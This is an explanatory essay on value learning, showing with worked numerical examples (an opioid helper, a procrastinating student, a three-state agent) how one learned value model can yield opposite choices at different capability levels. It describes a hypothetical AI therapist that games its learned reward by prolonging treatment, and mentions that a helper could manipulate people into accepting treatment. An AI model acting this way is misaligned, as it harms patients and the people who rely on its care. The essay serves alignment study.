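# Why the same learned values can recommend opposite actions to weak and strong AI systems

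## Value models, optimizers and capability

Value learning is the part of AI safety research that studies systems that learn what people want from evidence, such as their behaviour or their choices between examples, and then act on what they have learned. Researchers study it because goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to do that.

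Two AI systems with identical learned values can take opposite actions because one is more capable than the other. A weaker system might give a drug to a person who is dependent on it, while a stronger one might withhold the drug and treat the dependence. Explaining this requires separating two things that people often conflate when they talk about an AI's "values".

A value model, U, is a learned function that takes an outcome and returns a score estimating how much a person values it. It contains no instructions. An optimizer searches for actions whose outcomes U scores highly. It can be a planning program, a training procedure, or a loop that generates a hundred suggestions and keeps the one with the highest score. The person's true values, V, are the scores that a perfect value model would return. The argument assumes that V exists because U can only be right or wrong relative to it,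 although people's values are probably not settled enough to put a number on every possible outcome.

Optimizers choose between plans. A plan is a whole course of action, as opposed to its first step, and the option set A holds every plan that the optimizer can carry out. Results are uncertain, so each plan a comes with a probability p(o | a) for every outcome o that might follow it. The choice is then:

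chosen plan = the a in A with the highest EU(a), where EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × U(o)

For each plan, the optimizer multiplies the score U of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This total is the plan's expected U, and the optimizer picks the plan with the largest one. If catching a flight scores 100 and missing it scores 0, a taxi that arrives in time nine times out of ten has an expected U of 90. An outcome includes everything that follows from the plan, both early and late.

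### Options, foresight and search strength

Only U in the formula represents values. Everything else depends on capability, meaning what the optimizer can do. Its options are the plans in A. Its foresight is how far ahead and how accurately it predicts a plan's outcomes, which determines how good the probabilities p(o | a) are. Its search strength is how thoroughly it searches A before choosing a plan.

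Two people who both want to reach an airport cheaply and on time can differ in their options, foresight or search strength. Their options differ if only one owns a car, because the other cannot drive there even if driving would be the best plan. If both own cars but only one has heard that the motorway closes at noon, they have the same options but different foresight, so she takes the train while he drives into the jam. They differ in search strength if both have the same railway timetable, but one checks every connection while the other takes the first route that gets there.

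In practice, foresight and search strength overlap. Anyone who knows the rules of backgammon knows what each move does to the board and the odds of every roll. Yet the game has about 10²⁰ positions, and Sutton and Barto (2018) estimate in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day. Programs that can't solve a game exactly look some number of moves ahead and estimate the rest. More computing power lets them look further ahead and compare more moves, so the two abilities tend to rise together.

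An agent can also be short-sighted because of its values, even when it has good foresight. An exercise in the textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* offers a choice between a loop that gives a reward of 1 now and 0 on the next step, and a loop that gives 0 now and 2 on the next step. An agent that values a reward on the next step less than half as much as the same reward now prefers the first loop, even if it predicts both rewards perfectly. This impatience belongs in U, so making the agent more patient changes its values, whether or not its behaviour changes.

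### Learning a value model from behaviour or from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called reward. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this process. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, one of the founding papers, Ng and Russell (2000) state the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

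Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the method's pitfalls, lay out the steps. The learner starts with the situations that a person can be in, the actions open to them, and the effects of each action. It also has a record of what the person did: an expert driver's positions on the road, say, and the signals to the steering wheel and brakes. For each candidate reward function R it works out how probable that record would be if the person were pursuing R, and combines this with how plausible R was beforehand:

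P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(first action | R) × P(second action | R) × …

Most versions allow for noise, so the imagined driver usually takes the best action but sometimes makes a mistake. The reward function never appears in the data, so estimates of what the person values can be wrong.

Copying the driver would be simpler, but the main attraction of learning a reward function is that it carries over to new settings. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A copied habit suits the body and circumstances of the person who had it, whereas a machine with quite different abilities can take over a reward function and find its own way to score well. This is also why reversals are possible, since the machine may end up doing the opposite of what the person did.

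Good performance is weak evidence that the learner has found the right reward function. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, but it may never recover that function. A learned reward function is usually a neural network, so nobody can check it by reading it. In *GRACE*, by Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), a language model writes candidate reward functions as program code, and an evolutionary search keeps those that best explain the expert's behaviour. An engineer can then read the value model, which is separate from whatever optimizer later uses it.

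The other main route is the reward model, a value model that researchers train on human judgements and use to train or select an AI system's outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Christiano and colleagues used two neural networks, one to act and one to predict reward. The acting network produced behaviour in Atari games and simulated robotics. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better of each pair. The reward network then adjusted its scores to fit those choices, on the assumption that

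P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips. Equal totals give even odds, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher clip about an 88% chance. Meanwhile the acting network trained to raise its predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

In that experiment, the reward network kept changing as new comparisons arrived, so holding U fixed while the optimizer improves is a simplification. It makes the effect of capability visible, but not every system develops this way.

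### Reward, long-run value and action value

"Value" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the differences matter a lot when capability changes. Reward is what is good in itself at the moment it happens. The long-run value of a situation is the total reward to expect from then on. The action value of an act is the total reward to expect from doing it, given what the agent does afterwards. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, treats rewards as primary and values as predictions of them. In the formula, U, the score of an outcome, is the sum of the rewards along the way, weighted for time if the person is impatient.

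Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with golf. Every stroke has a reward of −1, whichever club the player uses. With only a putter, the player needs six strokes to reach the hole from the tee, so the tee's long-run value is −6. Once the player also has a driver, the best play is two drives and a putt, and the tee's value rises to −3. A ball in a sand trap has a value of minus infinity for a player with only a putter, because putting never gets it out. A driver can get it out, so the value becomes finite.

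Only reward could reasonably be expected to stay fixed when capability changes. Long-run values and action values are forecasts that depend on which options the optimizer has and how it uses them. When the optimizer gains options, or gets better at judging the ones it has, the old forecasts become out of date. A value model that has learned some of those forecasts will keep rating highly the methods that made sense for a weaker agent.

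This matters because there is good reason to think that learning methods do not reliably produce pure reward. A chess player may nearly always prefer the line that captures the opponent's queen. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, observe that a learner should conclude from this that the player wants to win, and that the queen matters only as a step toward winning. People who compare short clips judge them partly by what they expect to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the reward models in the 2017 experiments had learned anticipated reward.

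Marklund and Van Roy show what can go wrong using the example of a robot on a grid. A person wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly, and compares a one-step clip that ends at the left edge with a two-step clip that makes progress toward the treasure by another route. If the person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, they pick the first clip. A learner that knows the real layout, and assumes the person knows it too, can conclude that there is something valuable at the left edge. To fix this, Marklund and Van Roy fit a separate term for the person's estimate of what happens after the clip ends. This term absorbs the mistaken belief, and they prove that the remaining reward function matches the person's goals. The proof assumes, among other things, that the person does not expect anything in a clip to change the long run permanently, which is a strong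 assumption for many real decisions.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people judge a clip by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones available. A standard reward model fitted to such judgements approximates the "advantage" of each act, which is its action value minus the long-run value of the situation. They apply the same interpretation to the reward models behind ChatGPT and Llama 2, which score one reply at a time as though no conversation followed.

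In their simulations, treating the advantage as if it were reward changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 runs. But every run used the learned function in the same small world that had produced the comparisons, with the same actions available. The best available action changes when an optimizer gains options, so the result gives little reassurance about a more capable one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built a simple example in which even a slight mixing of means into ends leads an optimizer to perform poorly on the true reward. The example does not show how often real systems behave this way.

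### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Some researchers want their systems to learn the means people use to reach their goals. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, distinguished two kinds of value learning in his 2015 essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious value learner learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. Its subgoals over months or years might differ radically from the person's own. A narrow value learner learns the subgoals the person is already pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It doesn't try to replace those subgoals with better ones, except to correct errors the person would recognise.

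If an ambitious learner has learned the right values, we would hope to see reversals like the one in the drug case. A narrow learner is much less likely to produce one, because it has learned "get the prescription filled" as a goal. But its goals become outdated when circumstances change.

Christiano thought the ambitious version very hard because it needs answers to questions on which people are uncertain and inconsistent, and he doubted that a unified notion of "what I want" exists in many of these cases. He also accepted the objection to the narrow version that a sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than its user. He replied that some subgoals, such as keeping effective control of one's AI systems, hold up well at any level of capability, and that a narrow learner can keep asking its user questions as conditions change. This is plausible, but it depends on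 the learner having a sound concept of "effective control".

Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* classifies nearly all existing preference learning as narrow, including most inverse reinforcement learning. His definition differs a little from Christiano's. He calls learning narrow if it produces the behaviour people want within some limited domain, so a system that only imitates its supervisor qualifies, even if it has no explicit representation of preferences.

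### Systems without a separate value model

Shah's point applies to the AI systems that most people now use. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe a language model's writing as a decision problem without a given reward. The situation is the text so far, an action is the next word or fragment of a word, and each action is simply added to the text. Developers have to construct the reward from human data.

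During training, the reward model plays the part of U and the training algorithm is the optimizer. The two roles are also clearly separate when a developer draws several finished answers from a language model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. But a language model that answers by itself after training does not use the reward model. It is a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that goes straight from situations to actions, and a policy can determine behaviour without any scores inside it. Shah expects that any method that scales to human intelligence will have to infer preferences in some form, perhaps implicitly. Even if he is right, nobody can extract such preferences from one language model and install them unchanged in a stronger one, as they could with GRACE's code. The claim that two language models share the same values and differ only in capability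 is therefore a claim about how both behave, and it needs its own evidence.

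## A worked case: supplying a drug or treating the dependence

Take a constructed example. A man is dependent on an opioid, and an AI helper controls whether he gets it. The helper's value model looks at two features of the years that follow. Satisfied craving, s, is the relief of having the drug and not being in withdrawal. Flourishing, h, is how well the rest of his life goes. The helper has learned to count the two equally, but satisfied craving matters to him only a quarter as much as that:

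U = s + h

V = 0.25s + h

V gives craving some weight because relief is a benefit. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Heroin model: AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* imagines a drug that does nothing except cure its own withdrawal symptoms. Nobody gains by starting it, but anyone who has started gains by taking more.

The man's story can end in three ways:

| Outcome | s | h | U | V |
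|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued use | 20 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Relapse after refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In a relapse after refusal, he goes without the drug for a while and then finds it elsewhere. This outcome scores zero on the assumption that the relief he eventually gets only offsets the withdrawal. U's values for relapse and recovery are correct. Its only error is scoring continued use 15 points too high.

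Supplying the drug leads to continued use for certain. Withholding it leads to recovery with probability p, and otherwise to relapse. The expected scores under U are therefore:

EU(supply) = 20

EU(withhold) = p × 100 + (1 − p) × 0 = 100p

Under V, withholding also scores 100p, but supplying scores only 5.

A weak helper can refuse to hand over the drug but has no treatment to offer, so p is 0.1. Withholding the drug has an expected U of 10, compared with 20 for supplying it, so the helper supplies it. Under V, withholding scores 10 and supplying scores 5, so the helper should have refused.

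A strong helper has the same U, but it can arrange good treatment, such as medication and someone to check on him every week. This raises p to 0.6, so withholding the drug and treating him scores 60 under both U and V. Withholding the drug and doing nothing more still scores only 10. The strong helper therefore withholds the drug and treats the dependence, although nobody has corrected its values.

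### Where the choice switches

The switching point is the value of p at which supplying and withholding score the same. Under U this happens when 100p = 20, so p = 0.2. Under V it happens when 100p = 5, so p = 0.05. Supplying scores higher under both models when p is below 0.05, and withholding scores higher under both when p is above 0.2. The models rank the two actions differently only when p is between these values.

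| What the helper can do | p | U: supply / withhold | V: supply / withhold | Helper using U | Best under V | V lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, with almost no chance of recovery | 0.02 | 20 / 2 | 5 / 2 | Supplies | Supply | 0 |
| Refuse, with no treatment | 0.1 | 20 / 10 | 5 / 10 | Supplies | Withhold | 5 |
| Offer a poor treatment | 0.19 | 20 / 19 | 5 / 19 | Supplies | Withhold | 14 |
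| Offer a good treatment | 0.6 | 20 / 60 | 5 / 60 | Treats | Treat | 0 |

The error in U is the same in every row, but how much it harms the man depends on p. He loses 5 units of V at p = 0.1 and nothing at p = 0.6 or p = 0.02. At p = 0.02, refusal is so unlikely to lead to recovery that supplying the drug is better even under his true values.

Between the two switching points, the loss grows as the helper improves. The man keeps getting the drug, so his expected V stays at 5, while the expected V of treating him rises. The loss is 100p − 5, which climbs from zero at p = 0.05 to almost 15 just below p = 0.2, then disappears when the helper switches to treatment. Someone who watched only the helper's actions would not see the loss growing, because the helper supplies the drug throughout this range.

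The weak helper's mistake at p = 0.1 depends on both a poor treatment and a flawed value model, so improving either one enough would prevent it. If w is the weight on satisfied craving, then U = ws + h, supplying scores 20w, and the switching point is p = 0.2w. At p = 0.1, the weak helper refuses to supply the drug for any w below 0.5, so the learned weight doesn't have to equal the correct value, 0.25.

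By the same formula, a helper with p = 0.6 treats the man as long as w is below 3, which is twelve times the correct weight, so good treatment can hide a large error. If w is above 5, continued use scores more than recovery, and the helper supplies the drug even when it could cure him with certainty. More capability leads to treatment in this example only because U, despite its faults, ranks recovery above continued use. The error is still there even with w = 1, and a much stronger helper might act on it if it found a way to produce enormous amounts of satisfied craving.

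### Relapse and refusal of treatment

Two of the simplifications matter, and the first is scoring relapse as zero. *Recovery from opioid use on a neuropsychoanalytic service* quotes a warning from Nora Volkow, a longtime director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, that most patients relapse after detoxification alone and that their risk of overdose is then particularly high because they have lost their tolerance. So relapse after refusal could easily be worse than never having refused.

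Suppose relapse has a flourishing score of −6 instead of 0. At p = 0.1, withholding then has an expected V of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−6) = 4.6, slightly below the 5 for supplying. The weak helper's choice to supply the drug, previously a fault, is now correct. A change of 6 points on a scale of 100 therefore reverses the verdict on the weak helper. The verdict on the strong helper is much less sensitive to this score, because at p = 0.6 withholding still scores 57.6.

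The case also simplifies by assuming that the man accepts whatever treatment the helper offers. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may expect to relapse anyway. They argue that an assistant should still not promote his habit, for instance by offering him cigarettes at random moments, because his persistence does not show that he values smoking. Their example contains no reversal, since the assistant's abilities stay the same, but people like Bob show that p depends on more than the quality of the treatment.

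If the man in the constructed case accepts treatment with probability a, and has a 0.1 chance of recovery when he doesn't, then:

p = 0.6a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.5a

Under U, the choice switches at a = 0.2. If a helper has an excellent treatment that only one person in ten will accept, p = 0.15, so the helper keeps supplying the drug and loses 10 units of V. The helper's capability here therefore includes getting people to accept treatment. This is uncomfortable because a helper can raise a by explaining the treatment well or by manipulating the person, and neither U nor V as written distinguishes between the two.

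Armstrong's post also describes an AI that changes its mind about giving someone heroin, but it does so because it learns more about how people behave and revises its estimate of what they value. In the constructed case, that estimate stays fixed and only the chance of recovery changes.

### Recovery rates in practice

A recovery rate of 0.6 is plausible for opioid treatment. The RECOVER study followed former participants in trials of a long-acting injection of buprenorphine, a medication for opioid dependence. According to *Continued Posttrial Benefits of Buprenorphine Extended Release*, 62.5% of those who received injections for 13 to 18 months abstained from opioids for all 18 months of observation.

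The study gives less support to the low figure for the weak helper. Among people who had injections for two months or less, 36.6% stayed abstinent throughout. This is well above both switching points, so a helper using U would already withhold the drug from them. But these people had joined a treatment trial and received at least some care, so their results are a poor guide to what happens when a helper refuses the drug and offers nothing else. Volkow's statement that "most patients relapse" is compatible with any p below a half.

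We also can't attribute the gap between the two groups to longer treatment, because people who are doing well are more likely to stay in treatment, and the researchers' statistical weighting may not fully correct for this. The group that had three to five months of injections did worst, at 24.0%.

For smoking, even an established medicine can leave p in the range where U and V disagree. *Nicotine receptor partial agonists for smoking cessation*, a review of trials, compares varenicline and cytisine, two drugs that help people quit. In two studies with 2,131 participants, about 13 in 100 people on varenicline and 11 in 100 on cytisine were abstinent after six months or more. With the scores of the constructed case, a helper that could offer varenicline would have p = 0.13 and would go on supplying cigarettes, although treatment would be better under V. The scores for a smoker should be different,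 and a helper could offer counselling or try again after a failure. But a treatment that doctors reasonably prescribe may not be good enough to make up for an error in U.

Buprenorphine is itself an opioid, so a strong helper that stops supplying heroin and arranges buprenorphine is still arranging for the man to receive an opioid, possibly for years. Anyone who recorded its actions only as "gives opioid" or "gives no opioid" would miss the reversal. The change is in the plan as a whole, including which drug he takes, who supervises it, and what the treatment is meant to achieve.

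### A published example with a switching point

Marklund and colleagues analyse a more abstract case in which the same error can be disastrous or harmless. An agent moves between three states and tries to maximise its average reward per step. The common state gives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds only with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay as long as it likes or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

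Now suppose that the learned reward mistakes a means for an end. It is correct except in the intermediate state, where it is M/20 instead of −1. An agent that stays in the intermediate state forever collects M/20 per step. An agent that keeps going round collects M/20 + M per circuit, and a circuit takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average. Setting the two equal gives the switching point:

(M/20 + M) / (1/ε + 2) = M/20, so 1/ε = 19

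If the agent has to wait more than 19 steps on average to leave the common state, it gets stuck in the intermediate state. If the wait is shorter, it keeps returning to the goal, as the person wanted.

With M = 20 and an average wait of 50 steps, going round would earn about 0.37 per step in true reward, but the agent stays put and earns −1, the worst possible average. If the wait falls to 10 steps, the same learned reward leads it to go round and earn about 1.58, the best possible average. Marklund and colleagues treat the wait as a fact about the environment, but it could equally depend on the agent, since a more capable one might get back into position faster. In that case, the same slightly wrong reward function would lead a weak agent to the worst possible average and a strong agent to the best.

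Unlike in the drug case, going round is better under the true reward than staying in the intermediate state, however long the wait. So the range of disagreement has no lower end, and the weak agent's choice is never the best one available to it.

Greater capability doesn't always make up for a bad reward function. Marklund and colleagues also consider an extreme form of the same error, in which a learner mistakes the long-run value of each state for its reward. They prove that an agent optimizing this learned reward stays in the intermediate state for any ε between 0 and 1, provided M is large enough. Because long-run value depends on the length of the wait, the learned reward differs for each ε, so the result doesn't compare agents of different strengths under a single fixed U. It does show that whether greater capability helps depends on the size of the error and on whether the value model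 is relearned as conditions change.

Their hypothetical AI therapist is closer to the case of the man and his helper. It treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may repeatedly wash their hands or check locks. Human therapists often ask such a patient to resist the urge for a minute or so, then for longer and longer. A reward model trained on comparisons of therapists' transcripts is likely to reward the short abstentions for their own sake. Because a cured patient leaves and the therapist earns no more reward from them, the highest-scoring plan may be to ask for one-minute abstentions indefinitely.

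Getting better at curing people would not change this, because a cure is worth less than endless treatment under the learned reward, which corresponds to a w above 5 in the drug example. As Marklund and colleagues point out, a provider who noticed the behaviour would fix it, but the therapist might then settle on some other intermediate goal.

### An example without drugs

The argument also applies without an addiction. Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as a paper, and puts it off until the last day. A learner that assumes she is rational infers from the delay that she cares little about finishing.

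Suppose an assistant helping a student who keeps putting off essays makes a similar mistake, giving learning to work independently only half the weight it deserves. The assistant can write the essay, which brings 30 points of relief, or it can refuse and teach the student how to get started, which is worth 100 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Under the assistant's value model, those 100 points count as 50.

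A weak assistant can offer only a page of general study tips, so teaching succeeds 40% of the time. It scores teaching at 20 and writes the essay, although teaching would score 40 under the student's true values. A strong assistant can work out where the student gets stuck and plan the work in manageable pieces, so teaching succeeds 80% of the time. It scores teaching at 40 and teaches. Under U, teaching scores higher than writing the essay when its success rate is above 60%; under V, the threshold is 30%.

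Here U underrates the long-term benefit, whereas in the drug case it overrated the short-term one. Both errors affect the choice between two plans in the same way. Suppose the assistant's value model gives relief the correct weight but learning only half its proper weight. Doubling every score would correct the weight on learning and make the weight on relief twice what it should be, but all the assistant's decisions would stay the same.

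## Three ways in which capability reverses a choice

In the drug case, a single number, p, represented the helper's overall capability, but p could rise for several reasons. The strong helper may have had more options, with a treatment that the weak helper lacked. It may have had more foresight, if both had the treatment but only the strong helper knew how well it worked. Or it may have had greater search strength, if both would have judged the treatment plan correctly but the weak helper stopped searching before considering it. Any of these gains can turn supplying into withholding while U stays fixed, but a guarantee that holds for gains in options does not hold for gains in search strength.

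Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article on why good behaviour in a weak AI may not last, uses notation with similar parts: the policies an AI can understand and invent, its beliefs at a given time, and the best policy it has worked out how to achieve. In the article, the policies and beliefs both change as the AI matures, which is realistic, but changing one part at a time makes it easier to see what each contributes.

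### More options

Take a perfect maximizer, which always finds the plan with the highest expected U. Let A be its old set of options, and let B be A plus some new plans. Let x be its choice from A, and assume no two plans have the same expected U.

1. Since x was the best plan in A, EU(x) is higher than EU(a) for every other plan a in A.
2. Every plan in A is still available in B, with the same expected U as before.
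3. A plan that lost to x in A therefore cannot be the best plan in B, because x is there too and still beats it.
4. So the best plan in B is either x or one of the new plans.

Economists call this property alpha, or contraction consistency. They usually start with the larger set and say that if x is the best of many plans, it is still the best after some of the others are removed. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) cites a result by the economist Amartya Sen that choices fit a preference relation exactly when they satisfy both alpha and gamma, which requires that a plan chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from the two combined. Ranking plans by expected U is one such relation, so a perfect maximizer of a fixed U always satisfies alpha.

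This seems to forbid the reversal in the drug case, but only the first step reverses. The weak helper could supply the drug, for a score of 20, or withhold it, for 10. It rejected withholding, so no new option should make it choose that plan. The strong helper chooses a new plan, withholding and then treating, which scores 60 and begins with the same step as the rejected plan. It still rejects withholding without treating, which still scores 10.

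Someone who records only a helper's first steps will see it prefer supplying to withholding, then withholding to supplying, and may conclude that its values changed. Hudík's *When x Becomes x′* considers a similar pattern, in which a person picks x over y but picks y once z is also available. This conflicts with maximizing only if x and y are really the same things in both choices. Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) goes further, arguing that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives or norms. In one of his examples, a person always takes the second-largest slice of cake. When a third, larger slice is added, they take the slice they had passed over, which looks erratic to anyone who doesn't know they are being polite.

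The proof depends on two conditions that may not hold for real systems. One is that every plan available to the weak optimizer is also available to the strong one. A prominent AI service may be unable to do things that a hobbyist's program can do unnoticed. If the service can no longer supply the drug, it may well choose a plan that the weaker program rejected.

The other condition is that the new plans don't change the expected scores of the old ones. A helper that gains access to a pharmacy's records can order new medicines, but it may also learn from the records that the old drug is contaminated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* reports a common defence of alpha, which is that it covers only changes that give the agent no new information about how desirable the options are. The note adds that it is doubtful whether anyone can draw this line without relying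 on principles like alpha. The line is easier to draw when U and the probabilities p(o | a) are written down separately, because a change in p(o | a) for an old plan means that the optimizer has gained foresight as well as options.

### Complements and single crossing

A new option doesn't always reverse the first step. Whether it does depends on how the option combines with each of the steps available. Suppose that treatment does nothing for the man while he keeps receiving the drug, so that supplying scores 20 with or without it:

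| | No treatment | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 20 | 20 |
| Withhold | 10 | 60 |
| Advantage of withholding | −10 | +40 |

Withholding is worth 10 less than supplying when there is no treatment and 40 more when there is. Withholding and treating are therefore complements, meaning that each adds more value when combined with the other. The reversal requires them to be complements, because withholding has to be worse than supplying without treatment and better with it.

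If treatment instead added 50 points whether or not the man kept receiving the drug, treating him and supplying the drug would score 70, while treating him and withholding it would score 60. The strong helper would then treat him and keep supplying the drug. So the reversal depends both on how U scores craving and flourishing and on the medical assumption that treatment fails if the supply continues.

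Complementarity isn't enough to reverse the choice, though. Treatment might only shrink the disadvantage of withholding from 10 points to 5. Or treatment might be so unpleasant that it takes 45 points off either plan, leaving withholding with treatment at 15 and supplying with treatment at −25. Withholding still has a 40-point advantage if treatment is given, but the helper does better to skip the treatment and supply the drug, which scores 20.

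Capability often grows gradually. In the original case, the advantage of withholding over supplying was 100p − 20, which rises steadily from −20 at p = 0 and passes zero at p = 0.2. The helper therefore switches to withholding at that point and never switches back. This pattern is called single crossing, meaning that as capability rises, the advantage of one choice over another can go from negative to positive but not back.

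Single crossing comes from monotone comparative statics, the study in economics of when the best choice moves in only one direction as circumstances change. An early result, Topkis's theorem, applies when the advantage of the higher choice never shrinks as the circumstance increases. If the optimizer makes several decisions at once, they must also reinforce one another. *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that depends on the sign of the advantage rather than its size, which is why single crossing is enough. For several decisions at once, the paper adds a requirement called quasisupermodularity. Roughly, if more counselling is worthwhile when the man has few check-ups, it must still be worthwhile when he has many.

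A comparison between one weak system and one strong system may not require quasisupermodularity. In *A Comment on: "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, Amir and Rietzke (2025) show that this condition is unnecessary when comparing just two cases, such as the same decision-maker under two regimes. Single crossing remains prominent in their theory.

But a given value model need not satisfy single crossing. Suppose an extremely strong helper can make a synthetic drug that produces far more satisfied craving than the ordinary one. Under U, supplying now scores 150 and treatment only 90. As capability grows, the advantage of withholding goes from −10 to +40 to −60, so the helper supplies, then treats, then supplies again. Property alpha still holds, because the helper never goes back to supplying the ordinary drug for 20 points. It has found another new plan that also begins with supplying a drug.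 So one switch from supplying to treating does not rule out further switches.

### Longer foresight

Now suppose that the options never change. Supplying the drug gives 3 points now and −1 in each later period. Withholding it gives −2 now and +1 in each later period. U adds up the points over the whole outcome, but an optimizer with limited foresight counts only the first T periods, including the present one. The totals are:

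supply: 3 − (T − 1) = 4 − T

withhold: −2 + (T − 1) = T − 3

Supplying scores higher when 4 − T is greater than T − 3, which means when T is below 3.5. An optimizer that looks three periods ahead or fewer supplies the drug, and one that looks four or more ahead withholds it. The last column of this table adds a complication, a crisis that costs 10 points in the sixth period if the helper withheld the drug:

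| Periods counted (T) | Supply | Withhold | Withhold, with a crisis in period 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | −2 | 3 | −7 |
| 8 | −4 | 5 | −5 |
| 9 | −5 | 6 | −4 |

Without the crisis, the advantage of withholding is 2T − 7, which crosses zero once. With the crisis, the optimizer supplies at horizons of one to three periods, withholds at four and five, supplies again from six to eight, and withholds from nine. If the whole outcome lasts eight periods, the optimizer that sees three periods chooses correctly by luck, and the one that sees five chooses wrongly. Looking further ahead is guaranteed to produce a better choice, by U's measure, only if the optimizer can see everything that matters.

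A short horizon does more damage when the choice recurs. Suppose the helper in the case without a crisis decides afresh in every period and the effects add up. With a horizon of three, it always scores supplying at 1 and withholding at 0, so it supplies every time. In the tenth period the man gains 3 points from the new dose and loses 9 from the earlier ones. His total over the ten periods is −15, whereas withholding every time would have given him +25. The mounting losses never change the helper's decision, because the earlier doses do the same harm whatever it does next.

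An optimizer with perfect foresight can behave the same way if its value model is impatient. Suppose U multiplies each period's points by a factor d for every period of delay. Over an unlimited future, supplying is then worth 3 − d/(1 − d) and withholding is worth −2 + d/(1 − d). The two are equal when d is 5/7, or about 0.71. With any lower d, supplying scores higher under U, so longer foresight will never lead the helper to withhold. An observer who sees a helper supply the drug cannot tell whether it is short-sighted or impatient, but only a short-sighted helper will switch to withholding when its foresight improves.

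### More accurate foresight

Foresight also includes predictive accuracy. Suppose two helpers can offer the same treatment, which has a 0.6 chance of success, but one wrongly believes the chance is 0.15. Under U the switching point is 0.2, so this helper supplies the drug and the better-informed one treats him. If the first helper had instead believed the chance was 0.3, correcting this error would not have changed its choice, because 0.3 and 0.6 are both above the switching point.

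In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat capability as knowledge of the outcomes that each policy produces. The agent's reward function and set of policies stay fixed as this knowledge grows. The paper's example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which will probably just fall over and lie there. The same robot could do a great deal of good or harm if it knew which movements led to which results.

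More accurate beliefs can also make the man worse off. Suppose the helper believes the treatment works 30% of the time, when it actually works 15% of the time. Because of this mistake, the helper treats him, and his expected V is 15. Once it learns the true rate, it supplies the drug instead, and his expected V falls to 5 because the false belief no longer offsets the error in U.

This may seem to conflict with Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good, which says that it is always rational to gather reliable information before a decision if the information is free. But the theorem only promises a benefit by the optimizer's own standard. Suppose the helper thinks the treatment is equally likely to have a success rate of 0.6 or 0.1 with this patient, and a free test would tell it which:

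| | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| Treat without testing | 35 | 35 |
| Test, then treat if the rate is 0.6 and supply if it is 0.1 | 40 | 32.5 |

The test raises expected U by 5 and lowers expected V by 2.5, because when the news is bad the helper switches to supplying a drug that the man would be better off without. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, dispute the theorem on other grounds, arguing that looking first is rational only as a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. The test does that, so their objection doesn't affect the example.

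### Stronger search

An optimizer may never consider a good plan, even when the plan is available and the optimizer could predict its results correctly. Suppose one plan in fifty leads to good treatment, and the helper draws plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If it draws five plans, it has about a 10% chance of finding a treatment plan. If it draws a hundred, the chance is about 87%. As the helper draws more plans, it treats more often, so the reversal happens gradually.

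Property alpha can fail for an optimizer like this. If the only plans are supplying, withholding, and withholding with treatment, a helper that examines three plans always finds the treatment. Now suppose there are 97 more plans, all useless, and the helper examines three of the hundred at random. It finds the treatment plan only 3% of the time, and when it finds supplying but not treatment, it supplies, even though it rejected that plan when there were only three. Adding options makes its choices worse because it still examines only three plans. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, weakens property alpha (contraction consistency) and proves that this is logically equivalent to dropping the assumption that decision-makers fully perceive their own preferences among the options.

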